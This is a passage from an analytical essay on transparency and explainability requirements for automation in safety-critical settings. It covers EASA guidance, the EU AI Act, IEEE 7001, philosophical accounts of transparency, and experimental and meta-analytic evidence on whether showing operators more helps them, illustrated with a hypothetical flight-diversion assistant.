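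The post also reports that the division between operational and development explainability remains, but the levels have changed. A new Level 0 covers software that gathers and analyses information in the background without interacting directly with a user. "Human-AI teaming", which used to describe all of Level 2, now refers only to collaboration at Level 2B. For Level 3, the regulator has added "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the human overseer. As *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes it, this complicates the top of the 2024 table, because the overseeing system would need information about what the first system was doing even though no person was there to read an explanation.

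EASA's most recent description of transparency is broader than its 2024 definition of explainability, which covered only how an application produces its results. In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described transparency and explainability as the information that people need to understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs". It added that the level of explanation "should be fit for the safety and operational context".

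The September paper summarises the regulator's approach for other authorities, so the change in wording may not be deliberate. But the new wording would suit the diversion assistant better. The assistant ignores traffic, which is clearly a limitation, and a pilot can know this without knowing how the software scored Hanover. Under the older definition, a company could have argued that describing the scoring was enough.

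### Article 13 of the AI Act and intended purpose

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A deployer is the person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority in professional work. The diversion assistant's deployer would be the airline, whereas EASA's operational explainability is for the pilot.

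Article 13 relies mainly on instructions for use, which must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which using it could create risks. Where applicable, they must also describe any features that help explain its output. Good instructions for the assistant would warn the airline about nights when many flights divert at once, but the airline would have to pass the warning on to its pilots. Article 14, on human oversight, bears more directly on pilots because it requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly.

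The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider, usually the developer, intends for the system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The term affects more than the instructions, because Article 9, which Waller quotes, requires providers to identify the risks a system can pose when used "in accordance with its intended purpose". A company may therefore be tempted to describe the purpose narrowly. If the assistant's maker stated that it was only for diversions on nights with normal traffic, Hamburg's closure would fall outside the intended purpose.

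The Act limits this tactic in two ways. Advertising and sales material count as evidence of the intended purpose, so a company cannot easily sell the assistant for every diversion while excluding the difficult ones in the manual. Providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a crew is very likely to consult a diversion assistant when a major airport closes. EASA is more direct and suggests that authorities ask applicants what a system should not be used for.

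Article 13 applies to aviation indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation law so that the requirements for high-risk systems are taken into account in aviation rules, and NPA 2025-07 is part of the effort to write those rules. The maker of a cockpit assistant would therefore mainly have to satisfy aviation rules, and when it would have to do so depends on when EASA finishes them.

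In other fields, the provisions on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026 or August 2, 2027, depending on the kind of system. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act, would make these dates depend on when technical standards and other support are available, with December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 as the latest possible dates. The Commission explained that the standards were not ready and that some countries had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities. Without the standards, companies would have to work out for themselves what "sufficiently transparent" means.

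### IEEE 7001 and levels for each audience

The engineering association IEEE has tried to replace such general terms with defined levels. The draft standard that Skraaning and colleagues described became IEEE 7001, which the association approved in 2021. It gives each stakeholder group its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

For users, Level 1 is a manual that explains the general principles and gives examples of how the system behaves. Level 2 adds interactive training. At Level 3, a user can ask the system why it just did something, and at Level 4, a user can ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. At Level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to the user's needs. The scale for accident investigators mostly concerns what the system records. The diversion assistant could therefore reach Level 4 for pilots, by letting them ask what it would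 recommend if Hanover closed, but remain at Level 0 for investigators if it kept no record.

An airline could put these levels in a contract and check fairly easily whether the assistant met them, which is harder to do with a term like "sufficiently transparent". But the standard does not set the level a particular product must reach, so the airline or someone else has to choose it. A high level also guarantees little about the content of the answers, since an assistant at Level 4 could answer every hypothetical question but omit traffic every time.

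### Who decides what is sufficient

Critics can fairly object that words such as "appropriate", "relevant" and "sufficient" leave the standard to the company that has to meet it. Under Issue 02, the applicant assesses the need for explanation, defines what is relevant, sets the level of detail and chooses the timing. A manufacturer that wanted to save money on training could claim that pilots need very little explanation and then provide only that much. EASA does not set a pass mark for relevance, such as a minimum share of bad recommendations that pilots should be able to catch.

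General terms do have advantages. EASA can reject an application if it finds the reasoning weak, and no fixed list would suit both a traffic detector and a virtual co-pilot. EASA's main answer, however, is proportionality, meaning that the effort put into assuring a system should match the safety risk and how heavily people rely on its output. EASA also will not initially accept machine learning in components at the two highest assurance levels, which aviation generally reserves for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

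Proportionality determines how much evidence a company has to provide, but not what a pilot should be able to do with an explanation. It also requires someone to judge the risk correctly in advance. A limit of this kind would not have caught MCAS, because Boeing had rated its failure only as "major".

EASA also accepts that some models may be impossible to explain well enough. The company can then compensate with other protection, such as a monitor that checks the outputs and hands over to a conventional backup, or a switch that lets the user turn the function off. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. In Halldale, it calls "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. This would set a minimum that no risk assessment could lower. The association does not specify whether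 pilots themselves have to understand the system or whether it is enough that engineers do.

A backup works best when a simple check can detect a bad output, such as a runway that is too short for the aircraft. The same kind of check would have accepted Hanover, where the problem was traffic.

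## Transparency as answers to the questions of a given user

Several philosophers and computer scientists think that "transparent", like "sufficient" or "relevant", is incomplete until someone specifies for whom and for what purpose. "Hanover is close" is incomplete in the same way. Hanover is close to Hamburg and far from Madrid, and anyone can check the distance once the other place is named. Likewise, whether the diversion assistant is transparent depends on who wants to know what, and why, but once those are settled the answer is not a matter of taste.

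Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, conclude that different people and uses require different types of intelligibility, so designers should build autonomous technology differently depending on who has to understand it. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) applies a similar idea to technology in general. In some contexts, users only have to reason about how a device serves their aim, while in others they also have to reason about its structure and effects. A pilot choosing an airport usually only has to consider how the assistant helps with that choice, while a developer repairing the assistant also has to understand how it is built and what it does.

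### Fitting the explanation to its purpose

In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) argues that researchers disagree about how to explain machine-learning models largely because they have different aims. Each explanation has a topic (what it explains), a stakeholder (who receives it), a goal (why they want it) and an instrument (the method that produces it). The topic, stakeholder and goal determine which instruments are suitable.

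The descriptive part of the account sorts existing methods by these features. Buchholz compares two systems that each give their users a short sentence. One identifies the bird in a photograph and mentions its long white neck and red eye. The other controls a car and says that it is driving forward because its lane is clear. The bird system's sentence relates the picture to the label, while the car's sentence draws on the controller's internal state, in particular which parts of the scene it was attending to. The sentences have the same kind of reader but different topics, so the systems' designers needed different instruments.

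The normative part, which concerns what people ought to use, rests on a principle from the theory of knowledge that a person ought to adopt certain means to an end if and only if they further it. A loan applicant who knows nothing about machine learning and asks why the bank refused the loan should not get a detailed account of the model's internal processes. But an applicant interested in the subject might want that account as well as the reason for the refusal, so knowing who is asking is not enough to choose the instrument.

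The user's goal can rule out a type of explanation that otherwise looks suitable. A counterfactual explanation tells people what change to the input would have changed the output, for example that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. This may help someone contest the decision, but Buchholz reports the criticism that such an explanation is a poor guide to getting the loan next time, because it ignores how changing one thing affects others. An applicant who moved to a better-paid job, for instance, might lose points for having just started it.

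The diversion assistant could tell the pilot that it would have ranked Berlin first if the cloud at Hanover had been 300 feet lower. A pilot who wanted to know how firm the recommendation was could use this, and would watch the cloud. It would not tell the pilot whether Hanover had room for another aircraft.

Designers cannot decide what to show a pilot from Buchholz's principle alone. They have to test with pilots whether an explanation furthers the pilots' ends. Several instruments will usually further the same end, as Buchholz accepts, and a pilot with an engine out cannot read them all. The principle is more useful as a demand that whoever asks for transparency state the end in enough detail. Without that detail, nobody can judge whether a method is suitable, and Buchholz complains that neither the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, nor the draft AI Act gave it.

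### Understanding as the aim

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that all explanations of AI should aim at understanding, and that researchers have no clear goal until they work out what understanding is. One sign of understanding is the ability to say what would happen if things were different. For example, someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the planet knows why it is warming, but doesn't yet understand why if they can't say how a huge volcanic eruption would affect temperatures.

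By this test, a pilot who has read that the assistant chose Hanover for its weather and ground connections knows the reason for the choice. A pilot who understands the choice can also say what the assistant would do if the weather got worse, or if thirty other flights were heading for Hanover. The assistant would still recommend Hanover despite the other flights, and a pilot who could work that out would have discovered the gap in its data.

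How much a person can understand depends on their background, their interests and the time they have. Páez points out that a doctor or parole officer who uses a model is not supposed to become a computer scientist, and agrees with earlier critics that AI researchers too often build explanations for themselves. Of these factors, time has had the least attention. Páez found that none of the methods in a large 2018 survey came with a real experiment on how long people took to understand the result. Simplification helps, and Páez is willing to give up some literal truth to make a model easier to understand. An underground map, for example, distorts the distances between stations but has to get the lines and interchanges right.

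The user's needs are not the only consideration, however. Páez thinks it is usually not enough to know which inputs go with which outputs, because a pattern from past cases may not hold in new ones. People who change a setting and watch the result are generalising from a few examples. A pilot might do this with the assistant on ten ordinary flights and feel confident, without ever seeing it handle the closure of a major airport. To know whether the pattern will hold, the pilot has to know something about how the software works, though here it would be enough to know that traffic is not an input.

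### Roles, questions and access

In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) try to provide a procedure for checking a particular system, which neither Buchholz nor Páez does. They define a system as transparent to a stakeholder to the degree that the stakeholder's legitimate questions can be answered from its structure. Questions are legitimate if people need them answered to meet their responsibilities or exercise their rights. They applied the method to a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering, after more than ten hours of interviews with the municipality's staff and the tool's supplier.

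An assessor first maps how information moves through the system, marking the sites that hold it and the channels that transform it. In the recruitment tool, candidates answer questions in a chat, and the tool scores each answer separately, then combines the scores to produce a ranking. The diversion assistant uses forecasts, fuel and runway data to calculate scores, uses the scores to produce a ranking, and displays the ranking on the screen.

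The assessor then writes each question as a set of alternatives. Any map leaves some details open, so many more detailed systems could fit it. Call the set of these systems *P*, and call the alternatives *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on. The map fully answers the question if *P* lies inside exactly one alternative:

*P* ⊆ *A*ᵢ for exactly one *i*.

If the map rules out some alternatives but leaves more than one, it partly answers the question. It cannot answer a question that assumes something false. For example, asking why the diversion assistant gives traffic so little weight assumes that it gives traffic some weight, when it gives traffic none.

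A user can tell from the recruitment tool's map that the CV is not used in scoring, because no path leads from the CV to the score. The map gives only a partial answer to whether scoring is automatic. Three of the four scoring routes are automatic, but people score a minority of candidates by hand, and the map does not show which route a particular candidate took.

People in different roles have access to different information about a system. Brännström and colleagues therefore define a role as *R* = ⟨*Q*, *S*, *V*⟩, where *Q* is the set of legitimate questions, *S* is what people in the role know about the system's structure, and *V* is the set of actual values they can read from screens or logs. They compare *S* to a manual in a drawer and *V* to a wall of live gauges. People need the manual to interpret the gauges, but it doesn't contain the current readings. Questions about how the system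 works must be answerable from *S*, and questions about a particular case from *V*. Under the strict definition, a system is transparent to a role only if this holds for every question in *Q*.

Under a further rule, the scores a pilot can see do not count as an explanation of the ranking until someone describes any hidden influence on it or rules one out. If the ranking may also depend on something undisclosed, such as which airports have a contract with the airline, the pilot cannot conclude that the weather, fuel and runway scores produced it.

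Suppose the pilots using the diversion assistant have the coloured table and a manual that lists the criteria without stating that the list is complete. The developers have the scoring formula, and the airline stores the inputs and scores from each flight but not what the screen showed.

| Role | Question | Information available | Can they answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Does Hanover meet the limits for runway, weather and fuel? | The coloured table | Yes |
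| Pilot | Does the ranking take account of traffic? | A list of criteria that may be incomplete | No |
| Pilot | Does Hanover have room? | Nothing in the assistant | Only by asking air traffic control |
| Developer | Why did Hanover outscore Berlin? | The formula and the stored inputs | Yes |
| Certifier | When does the advice stop being good? | The formula and tests in normal traffic | Partly |
| Investigator | What did the crew see before choosing? | Stored inputs and scores, but no record of the screen | Partly |
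| Passenger | Why are we landing at Hanover? | Announcements | Only through the crew |

The table separates two problems that are easy to confuse. The developers already know that the ranking ignores traffic, so they could tell the pilot with a single line in the manual or on the screen. But the assistant has no traffic data, so the screen cannot show whether Hanover has room unless the airline connects a new source of information.

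In the municipality, Brännström and colleagues rated 24 questions from five roles under three possible ways of installing the same tool. If the tool only collected applications and checked basic requirements, recruiters could tell whether a candidate met the criteria for the job. If its ranking decided who got an interview, recruiters could not tell this for the rejected candidates, because no person would have assessed them. The tool was the same in both cases, so this difference is hard to explain if transparency is a property of the tool alone.

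More automation did not always reduce transparency. Before the municipality adopted any tool, its personnel managers could not reconstruct hiring decisions from the records, because recruiters and managers made some choices in meetings without taking proper notes. With the tool's scores, they could have partly explained a decision. After the assessment, the municipality began to log these decisions, and the supplier had to disclose which candidates people had scored by hand.

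This is one case, and the ratings for the three installations are predictions, since the tool was not yet in use. The researchers also chose the example questions and made the ratings, and Brännström co-owns the firm that carried out the assessment. The fixes are better evidence for the method than the ratings are, because they show that it found faults both organisations were prepared to correct.

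The largest gap in the method is that it doesn't consider whether people can understand the answer. Brännström and colleagues leave this out deliberately because the answer has to exist first. Under their method, a warning about traffic on page 212 of the manual would make the pilot's question answerable, even with an engine out and ten minutes to decide. A usable definition would have to add Páez's conditions about background and time, or something like EASA's requirements for timing and detail.

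### What people say they need

The questions in the table are guesses about what each role wants to know. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) asked people directly in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, though about generative AI such as chatbots, not cockpits. Between October 2025 and April 2026, they surveyed 250 end-users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy, recruited through an online research platform and personal contacts. Respondents rated the importance of 13 features, including sources, confidence indicators and independent audits, and reported whether a tool they used had them. The researchers also ran a focus group with some of the end-users.

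Only 28% of end-users thought that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The groups gave the features similar ratings for importance, but end-users were much less likely to report having them. This may be partly because they don't know where to look. 29% of end-users knew of system cards, compared with 73% of builders. System cards are the documents in which developers describe how a system works and where it fails.

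When end-users, builders and policymakers all had to judge a chatbot's answer in the same low-stakes scenario, each group most often chose sources, a plain explanation and a confidence indicator. Their choices changed when Smith and colleagues gave each group a more serious scenario of its own. Among end-users with a health question, the share who wanted to know what the system should not be used for rose from 12% to 44%. Among builders choosing between AI models, the share who picked at least one governance feature, such as an audit or information about training data, rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers still had to judge a chatbot's answer and did not shift towards governance features.

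This suggests that what people are doing matters at least as much as their job title. The evidence is confounded, because the serious scenarios changed the subject, the stakes and sometimes the task all at once. But it still counts against relying only on one list of requirements for "users" and another for "developers".

People may also ask for information that doesn't help them. End-users reported one of their largest shortfalls for confidence indicators. But *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021), a study of people with and without a background in AI, found that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, and that those with the background were more inclined to over-trust them. A pilot might be glad to see "94% confident" next to Hanover but trust the number too much.

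In public services, people often have no choice about the system that decides on their benefits or parking fines. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) calls transparency meaningful when it connects with people's own experience, gives them some way to act, and is technically possible to produce. For example, learning that the benefits office used the wrong income figure is much more useful to someone who can appeal the decision.

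Meaning in this sense also varies with the audience. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of freedom of information requests, which are opaque to many individuals but useful to a committed citizens' group. Their account is conceptual and they did not test it, but it makes explicit that an answer can be available and clear and still give a person no way to act on it, a point the recruitment study mostly took for granted.

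### Who decides which questions count

If transparency depends on a purpose, then whoever sets the purpose can make almost any system count as transparent. Boeing defended leaving MCAS out of the manual in this way. Buchholz takes people's ends as given, and Brännström and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not determine which roles or needs are appropriate. The purpose has to come from somewhere else, and there are three main candidates.

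The law can require a manufacturer to answer certain questions. Brännström and colleagues cite the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that other rights often determine what transparency should include. People with a right to correct errors need to see the errors, and people with a right not to suffer discrimination need to see which factors the system used.

The law is often too vague to settle what a particular person may ask. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) complains that European demands for "meaningful information" have left lawyers and engineers to speculate about what transparency means, and lists seven definitions used in different fields. Legal rules can even work against disclosure, as the US rule on the contents of flight manuals did with MCAS.

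The user whose questions matter could instead be the person affected by the system. Mei and colleagues want explanations that are honest, suit the user, and help explain what users observe in their own dealings with the system. Murray-Rust and colleagues point to workshops in which residents help design public services, and to procedures for contesting decisions. In Finland, residents at such workshops asked for human review and for options to consent to the use of their data, and their answers shaped guidelines for public-sector AI. Another advantage of letting people contest a decision is that they can do so before they fully understand how it was made.

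People cannot ask about something they don't know exists. Before the Lion Air crash, 737 MAX pilots had no reason to ask what MCAS would do with a faulty sensor. Brännström and colleagues describe a milder case, in which job candidates assume that the chatbot judges the conversation as a whole, so they would not think to ask why their fifth answer was scored without regard to their fourth. Murray-Rust and colleagues also warn that consultation can have no real influence on the design, and that taking part requires some knowledge of data and technology.

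Brännström and colleagues prefer to derive the user's questions from **the duties of the role**. Recruiters had to treat candidates equally long before they used software, and a new tool should not make that impossible. The same reasoning works well in a cockpit. The pilots are responsible for landing somewhere safe, so they may ask whether Hanover has room even if the assistant's maker restricted its intended use to nights with normal traffic. They are also responsible for controlling the aircraft, so they may ask what can move the stabiliser. Duties are the best of the three starting points for operators, because the manufacturer cannot remove them by describing the product more narrowly, and because they can justify telling pilots something the pilots had not thought to ask.

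A user's duties don't fully determine which questions a system should answer. Brännström and colleagues report that many organisations struggle to say what their own obligations are once AI is involved. Passengers and job candidates have few duties towards the system, so their questions must rest on rights. A duty to land safely also doesn't settle how much detail a pilot should get, since someone could cite it to justify showing either one line on the screen or the whole scoring formula. Employers can also change duties. If an airline told its crews to accept the top recommendation unless it broke a landing limit, they would no longer have a formal reason to ask about traffic, but they would still need to know whether Hanover had room.

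## Whether showing operators more improves their performance

Designers cannot foresee every question that a crew's duties will raise, so they may be tempted to put as much as possible on the screen. Definitions that measure transparency by the amount disclosed encourage this, and the usual justification is that people work better with automation when they can see more of it. Experiments can test that claim, but they can't refute the definitions, because someone could count every extra item on a screen as transparency and still admit that some items get in the way. But a buyer or regulator who asks for more transparency in this sense needs to know whether it will make the work safer.

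### Three experiments in a nuclear simulator

Some of the most realistic evidence comes from three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the whole plant rather than a single task.

Two of the experiments concerned automation of single components, such as controllers, interlocks and short automatic programs. The crews ran the plant themselves and responded when something went wrong. Van de Merwe and colleagues say the transparent version showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, gave controllers and programs their own detailed displays, and reported in words what the automation was doing.

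With this version, crews responded faster to minor and major upsets, noticed more deviations in the process, and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up sequence. They also rated the work as less complex. They rated their own situation awareness higher only when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

In the remaining experiment, software started up the plant from cold by working through the procedures, while the crew watched and stepped in if the sequence was interrupted. In the less transparent version, the crew had to work out the start-up's progress from readings such as temperatures and pressures. The transparent version added two displays showing the current part of the sequence, any alerts, and the software's past and upcoming actions.

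With the extra displays, crews achieved their goals no more often, and their workload, situation awareness and ratings of their own performance stayed about the same. They also detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about extending the transparency principle from components to agents.

### Why the start-up displays did not help

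The most likely explanation is where the information appeared. In the component experiments, an operator who looked at a valve could see its controller's activity in the same place. The start-up displays were separate, so operators had to look away from the plant to read them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews could not watch both the process and the software, and that the new displays drew their attention. This fits the results well, because the crews missed events in the plant. Skraaning and colleagues also cite a 2009 simulator experiment as evidence that visible automation can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks.

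The crews' role had also changed to mostly watching, which, as Bainbridge pointed out, people do badly for long periods. This might explain why the extra displays brought no benefit, but it does not by itself explain why crews with the displays noticed less than crews without them, who were also mostly watching.

Another possibility is that the displays gave the crews little information they needed. When a controller compensates for a leak, showing its activity reveals an important problem that would otherwise be hidden. But a licensed crew that knows the start-up procedure and can see the plant heating up may not gain much from a list of completed steps.

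The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the type of automation, the crew's role and the layout all changed together. Researchers could test the effect of layout by showing the procedure software's activity on the plant displays, beside the equipment it operates. If crews then noticed as many deviations as before, the problem would be the separate displays rather than showing operators what an agent is doing.

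### Testing the SAT model

Chen and colleagues designed the SAT model for agents, so the start-up experiment raises doubts about its usefulness. Most direct tests of the model have used military tasks, such as choosing between an agent's plans for several unmanned vehicles or watching a robot that accompanies soldiers. Researchers usually compare a screen that shows only the agent's basic plan with screens that add its reasoning, predictions and uncertainty.

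Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the tests available by 2020. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reported much more favourable results from 131 students.

| Outcome | Tests up to 2020, as reviewed by Skraaning and colleagues | Tatasciore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Sometimes better, but without steady gains from level to level | More accurate use of advice and faster decisions |
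| Workload | Mostly weak or insignificant effects; one large effect on some aspects of workload | Lower |
| Trust | A convincing increase in one experiment; in another, only in certain blocks of trials | Higher |
| Situation awareness | Small gains in one experiment, none in another; several did not report it | Not among the reported outcomes |

Tatasciore and colleagues had each student complete 200 missions. In each, software recommended one of two vehicles, and the student had to decide whether that vehicle was the better choice given its travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could detect it. The software was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, the screen showed only how the software had weighted these criteria. In the other half, it also showed which environmental factors the software had used and their predicted effects on each vehicle.

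This is good evidence that a fuller display can help people check advice, but the task suited the display because the students could judge every recommendation from information on the screen. A pilot using the diversion assistant cannot do this, because the assistant has no traffic data.

The effect on workload may depend on how designers present the extra information. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues describe, participants supervised a robot that reported what it detected and how it was responding. A more transparent version also gave the purpose of the response, such as avoiding a collision. Workload scores rose, mainly on the scale for physical demand, though participants had no extra physical work. The experimenters thought participants had counted the additional reading as physical effort. By contrast, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation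 in Automation Reliability* reports faster decisions and lower workload with a more transparent display, and suggests that icons and graphics may have spared participants the reading that other experiments required.

Results on situation awareness are harder to interpret, because researchers measure it in different ways. SAGAT, a common method, pauses a simulation and tests what people know about it, while SART asks them to rate their own awareness. In an experiment on helicopters working with unmanned aircraft, transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART scores. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. That possibility also weakens the evidence from the nuclear experiments, which used SART to measure the improvement in situation awareness.

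*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a synthesis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance, so operators with better awareness will not necessarily perform better.

### Why the SAT tests are hard to compare

Skraaning and colleagues distinguish verifying the SAT model, which means checking that a display implements it, from validating it, which means checking that it correctly predicts how people will perform. Because designers put the same content at different levels, researchers often cannot verify the displays. If one team's Level 2 screen includes information that another team saves for Level 3, their results may differ because of the screens rather than the model.

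The early tests also lacked a baseline condition in which people saw nothing about the agent. They compared Level 1 with Levels 1 to 3, which can show what the added information does but not whether Level 1 information itself improves performance. Tatasciore and colleagues' less transparent display likewise included some Level 1 information.

Experiments usually add the levels cumulatively, so the amount of information and its content change together. If people do better when a screen adds the agent's predictions, that may be because predictions are useful for that task. The same number of extra facts about the agent's battery might not have helped. These experiments therefore cannot support a general claim about the effect of the amount of information, even when people perform better with the fuller screen.

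Skraaning and colleagues judged it premature to accept SAT as verified or validated. Tatasciore and colleagues provide further evidence that SAT-inspired displays can help with one type of task, but they also consulted Australia's defence organisation about what to show. The benefit may come as much from that organisation's knowledge of the task as from SAT.

### Counting results across seventeen studies

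Van de Merwe and colleagues looked beyond SAT. They searched three databases for peer-reviewed work published from 2000 to early 2021 and found 1,714 records. After removing 139 duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, they read 59 papers in full and kept 17. To be included, a study had to compare degrees of transparency in a safety-critical setting and measure situation awareness, workload or operator performance. The oldest of the 17 dated from 2014.

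Nine of the seventeen studies were military. There were two each from driving, civil aviation and civil defence, and one each from nuclear power and robotics. Van de Merwe and colleagues grouped the studies by what the operator had to do.

| Operator's task | Studies | Performance | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the automation's proposals | 6 | Mostly better judgement of proposals; mixed effects on speed | No change found | Measured in one study, where SAGAT and SART disagreed |
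| Supervise and step in | 5 | Mostly better, except in the nuclear start-up and robot experiments | Mostly lower, but higher with the robot | Some improvements |
| Only watch | 6 | Rarely measured | Mixed | Mostly no effect |

Only two of the seventeen studies found that transparency increased workload, but it did not reliably reduce workload either. Skraaning and Jamieson's three experiments count as one study in this total.

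The studies of operators who respond to proposals are the most relevant to the diversion assistant, and one of them used a very similar system. Airline pilots acting as ground operators had to find alternative landing sites for aircraft that could not reach their destinations. Software recommended diversions, and the pilots had to check them. With more transparency, they checked the proposed plans less. Checking less saves time if the display already contains what the pilots would have looked up, but it is dangerous if a recommendation depends on something the display leaves out.

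Counting how many studies found a benefit and how many did not has serious limits. A simple count gives the smallest study, with 10 participants, as much weight as the largest, with 176, and it treats a tiny improvement the same as a huge one. Worse, an experiment that finds no effect was often too small to detect one. Suppose transparency always produced a modest benefit, and each experiment had a one-in-three chance of detecting it. About two-thirds of the experiments would then report no effect, and a reader who counted them might conclude that transparency usually doesn't help.

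Twelve of the seventeen studies used students or other people without expertise in the task, which makes it harder to apply the results to pilots or control-room crews. Only five measured situation awareness, workload and performance together, so there is little evidence on whether transparency improves performance by improving awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues wanted to compare the sizes of the effects, but some of the studies reported too few statistics.

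### Two meta-analyses that disagree

A meta-analysis combines the sizes of the effects that studies found, instead of counting how many studies found a benefit or a harm. Two meta-analyses from 2023 seem to contradict each other. Sargent, Walter and Wickens covered 81 studies and found large benefits from transparency, while Rajabiyazdi pooled ten and could not conclude that it improves task performance on average.

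Both express results on a scale that lets researchers combine experiments with different tasks. A common measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups:

*d* = (*M*ₜ − *M*꜀) / *s*.

Here *M*ₜ is the average with transparency, *M*꜀ is the average without it, and *s* is the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

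*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) gives the main effect sizes from Sargent and colleagues. A negative number for errors means people made fewer errors.

| Effect of introducing or increasing transparency | Overall | Routine work | Recovery after the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
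| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, add that Sargent and colleagues found a medium-sized improvement in speed. The reduction in errors, however, is less than half as large when the automation has failed, which is when operators most need help. This weakens the otherwise strong case for showing operators more.

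Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, used narrower eligibility criteria. Experiments had to be randomised controlled trials, define transparency as disclosing information about the automation, and involve uncertain situations where people were vulnerable to the consequences. They also had to make one of three comparisons, which added one, two or more than two types of information. From 660 articles found by searching and 629 from reference lists, Rajabiyazdi identified 46 eligible experiments, of which 30 measured task performance.

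The analysis of ten studies used only comparisons that added one type of information. For example, an experiment could compare showing the automation's current status with showing nothing, or showing its status and reasons with showing its status alone. A study that added reasons, predictions and uncertainties to a recommendation all at once would not qualify. Sargent and colleagues used a broader approach that covered any introduction of transparency or increase in its level.

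This probably explains much of the conflict. Adding one type of information should usually improve performance less than completely redesigning a display. Sargent and colleagues also pooled very different things as transparency. According to Pharmer and colleagues, these included the raw data behind the automation's advice, its confidence in its judgement, and instructions about its algorithm. The average effect of such a mixture can be large because a few forms work very well.

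The two analyses also use different measures of success. Sargent and colleagues separated errors from speed, while Rajabiyazdi pooled measures of task performance. If a display made people more accurate but slower, the gain in accuracy would be obvious in a table of error rates but less obvious in a pooled measure.

Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* concludes only that its ten studies do not establish an average improvement in performance among comparable studies. With so few studies, the data could be compatible with either a useful benefit or none.

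### The average effect and the next display

Rajabiyazdi also asked what would happen if designers made a new system transparent, which is closer to what an airline wants to know. The analysis assumes that the true effect differs from study to study, an approach known as a random-effects model. It estimates the average effect as

*μ* = Σ*wᵢdᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*, with *wᵢ* = 1 / (*vᵢ* + *τ*²).

In this formula, *dᵢ* is the effect in study *i*, *vᵢ* is the uncertainty due to that study's limited sample, and *τ*² is the variation in true effects between studies. More precise studies receive more weight. A confidence interval gives a plausible range for the average, while a prediction interval gives a range for the true effect in a new study. The usual formula for the prediction interval is

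*μ* ± *t*√(*τ*² + *SE*²),

where *SE* is the standard error of the average and *t* is a multiplier that depends on the number of studies.

Suppose ten studies gave an average benefit of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.5. The average effect would almost certainly be positive, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. But the prediction interval for the next display would run from about −0.8 to 1.6, so that display might greatly improve its operators' performance or badly harm it. A clearly positive average can therefore be a poor basis for requiring every system to show more.

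Rajabiyazdi tried to find out where transparency helps by grouping the ten studies by the number of tasks participants had to do and their skill level. Some groups contained only one or two studies, too few to settle anything. Rajabiyazdi had also not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones.

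In a separate experiment, Rajabiyazdi asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing, with advice from a machine-learning model. The students saw which measurements had weighed most in the model's decision, the rules it had followed, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that showing the model's rationale improved performance, trust, workload or reliance. The sample was small, but the result suggests that seeing a model's reasoning does not always help people, even when the reasoning is fairly simple.

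### Explanations compared with AI alone

A newer meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), combined 33 studies from 27 articles on explanations of machine-learning models. Every study measured whether people made correct decisions in classification tasks, where they choose between set options.

People who received an AI system's prediction with an explanation did considerably better than people who had no help, with a pooled effect of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). But this difference includes the benefit of the prediction itself. When Haag compared predictions with explanations to predictions alone, the effect was 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person with an explanation does better than about 54% of people without one, where 50% would mean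 no difference.

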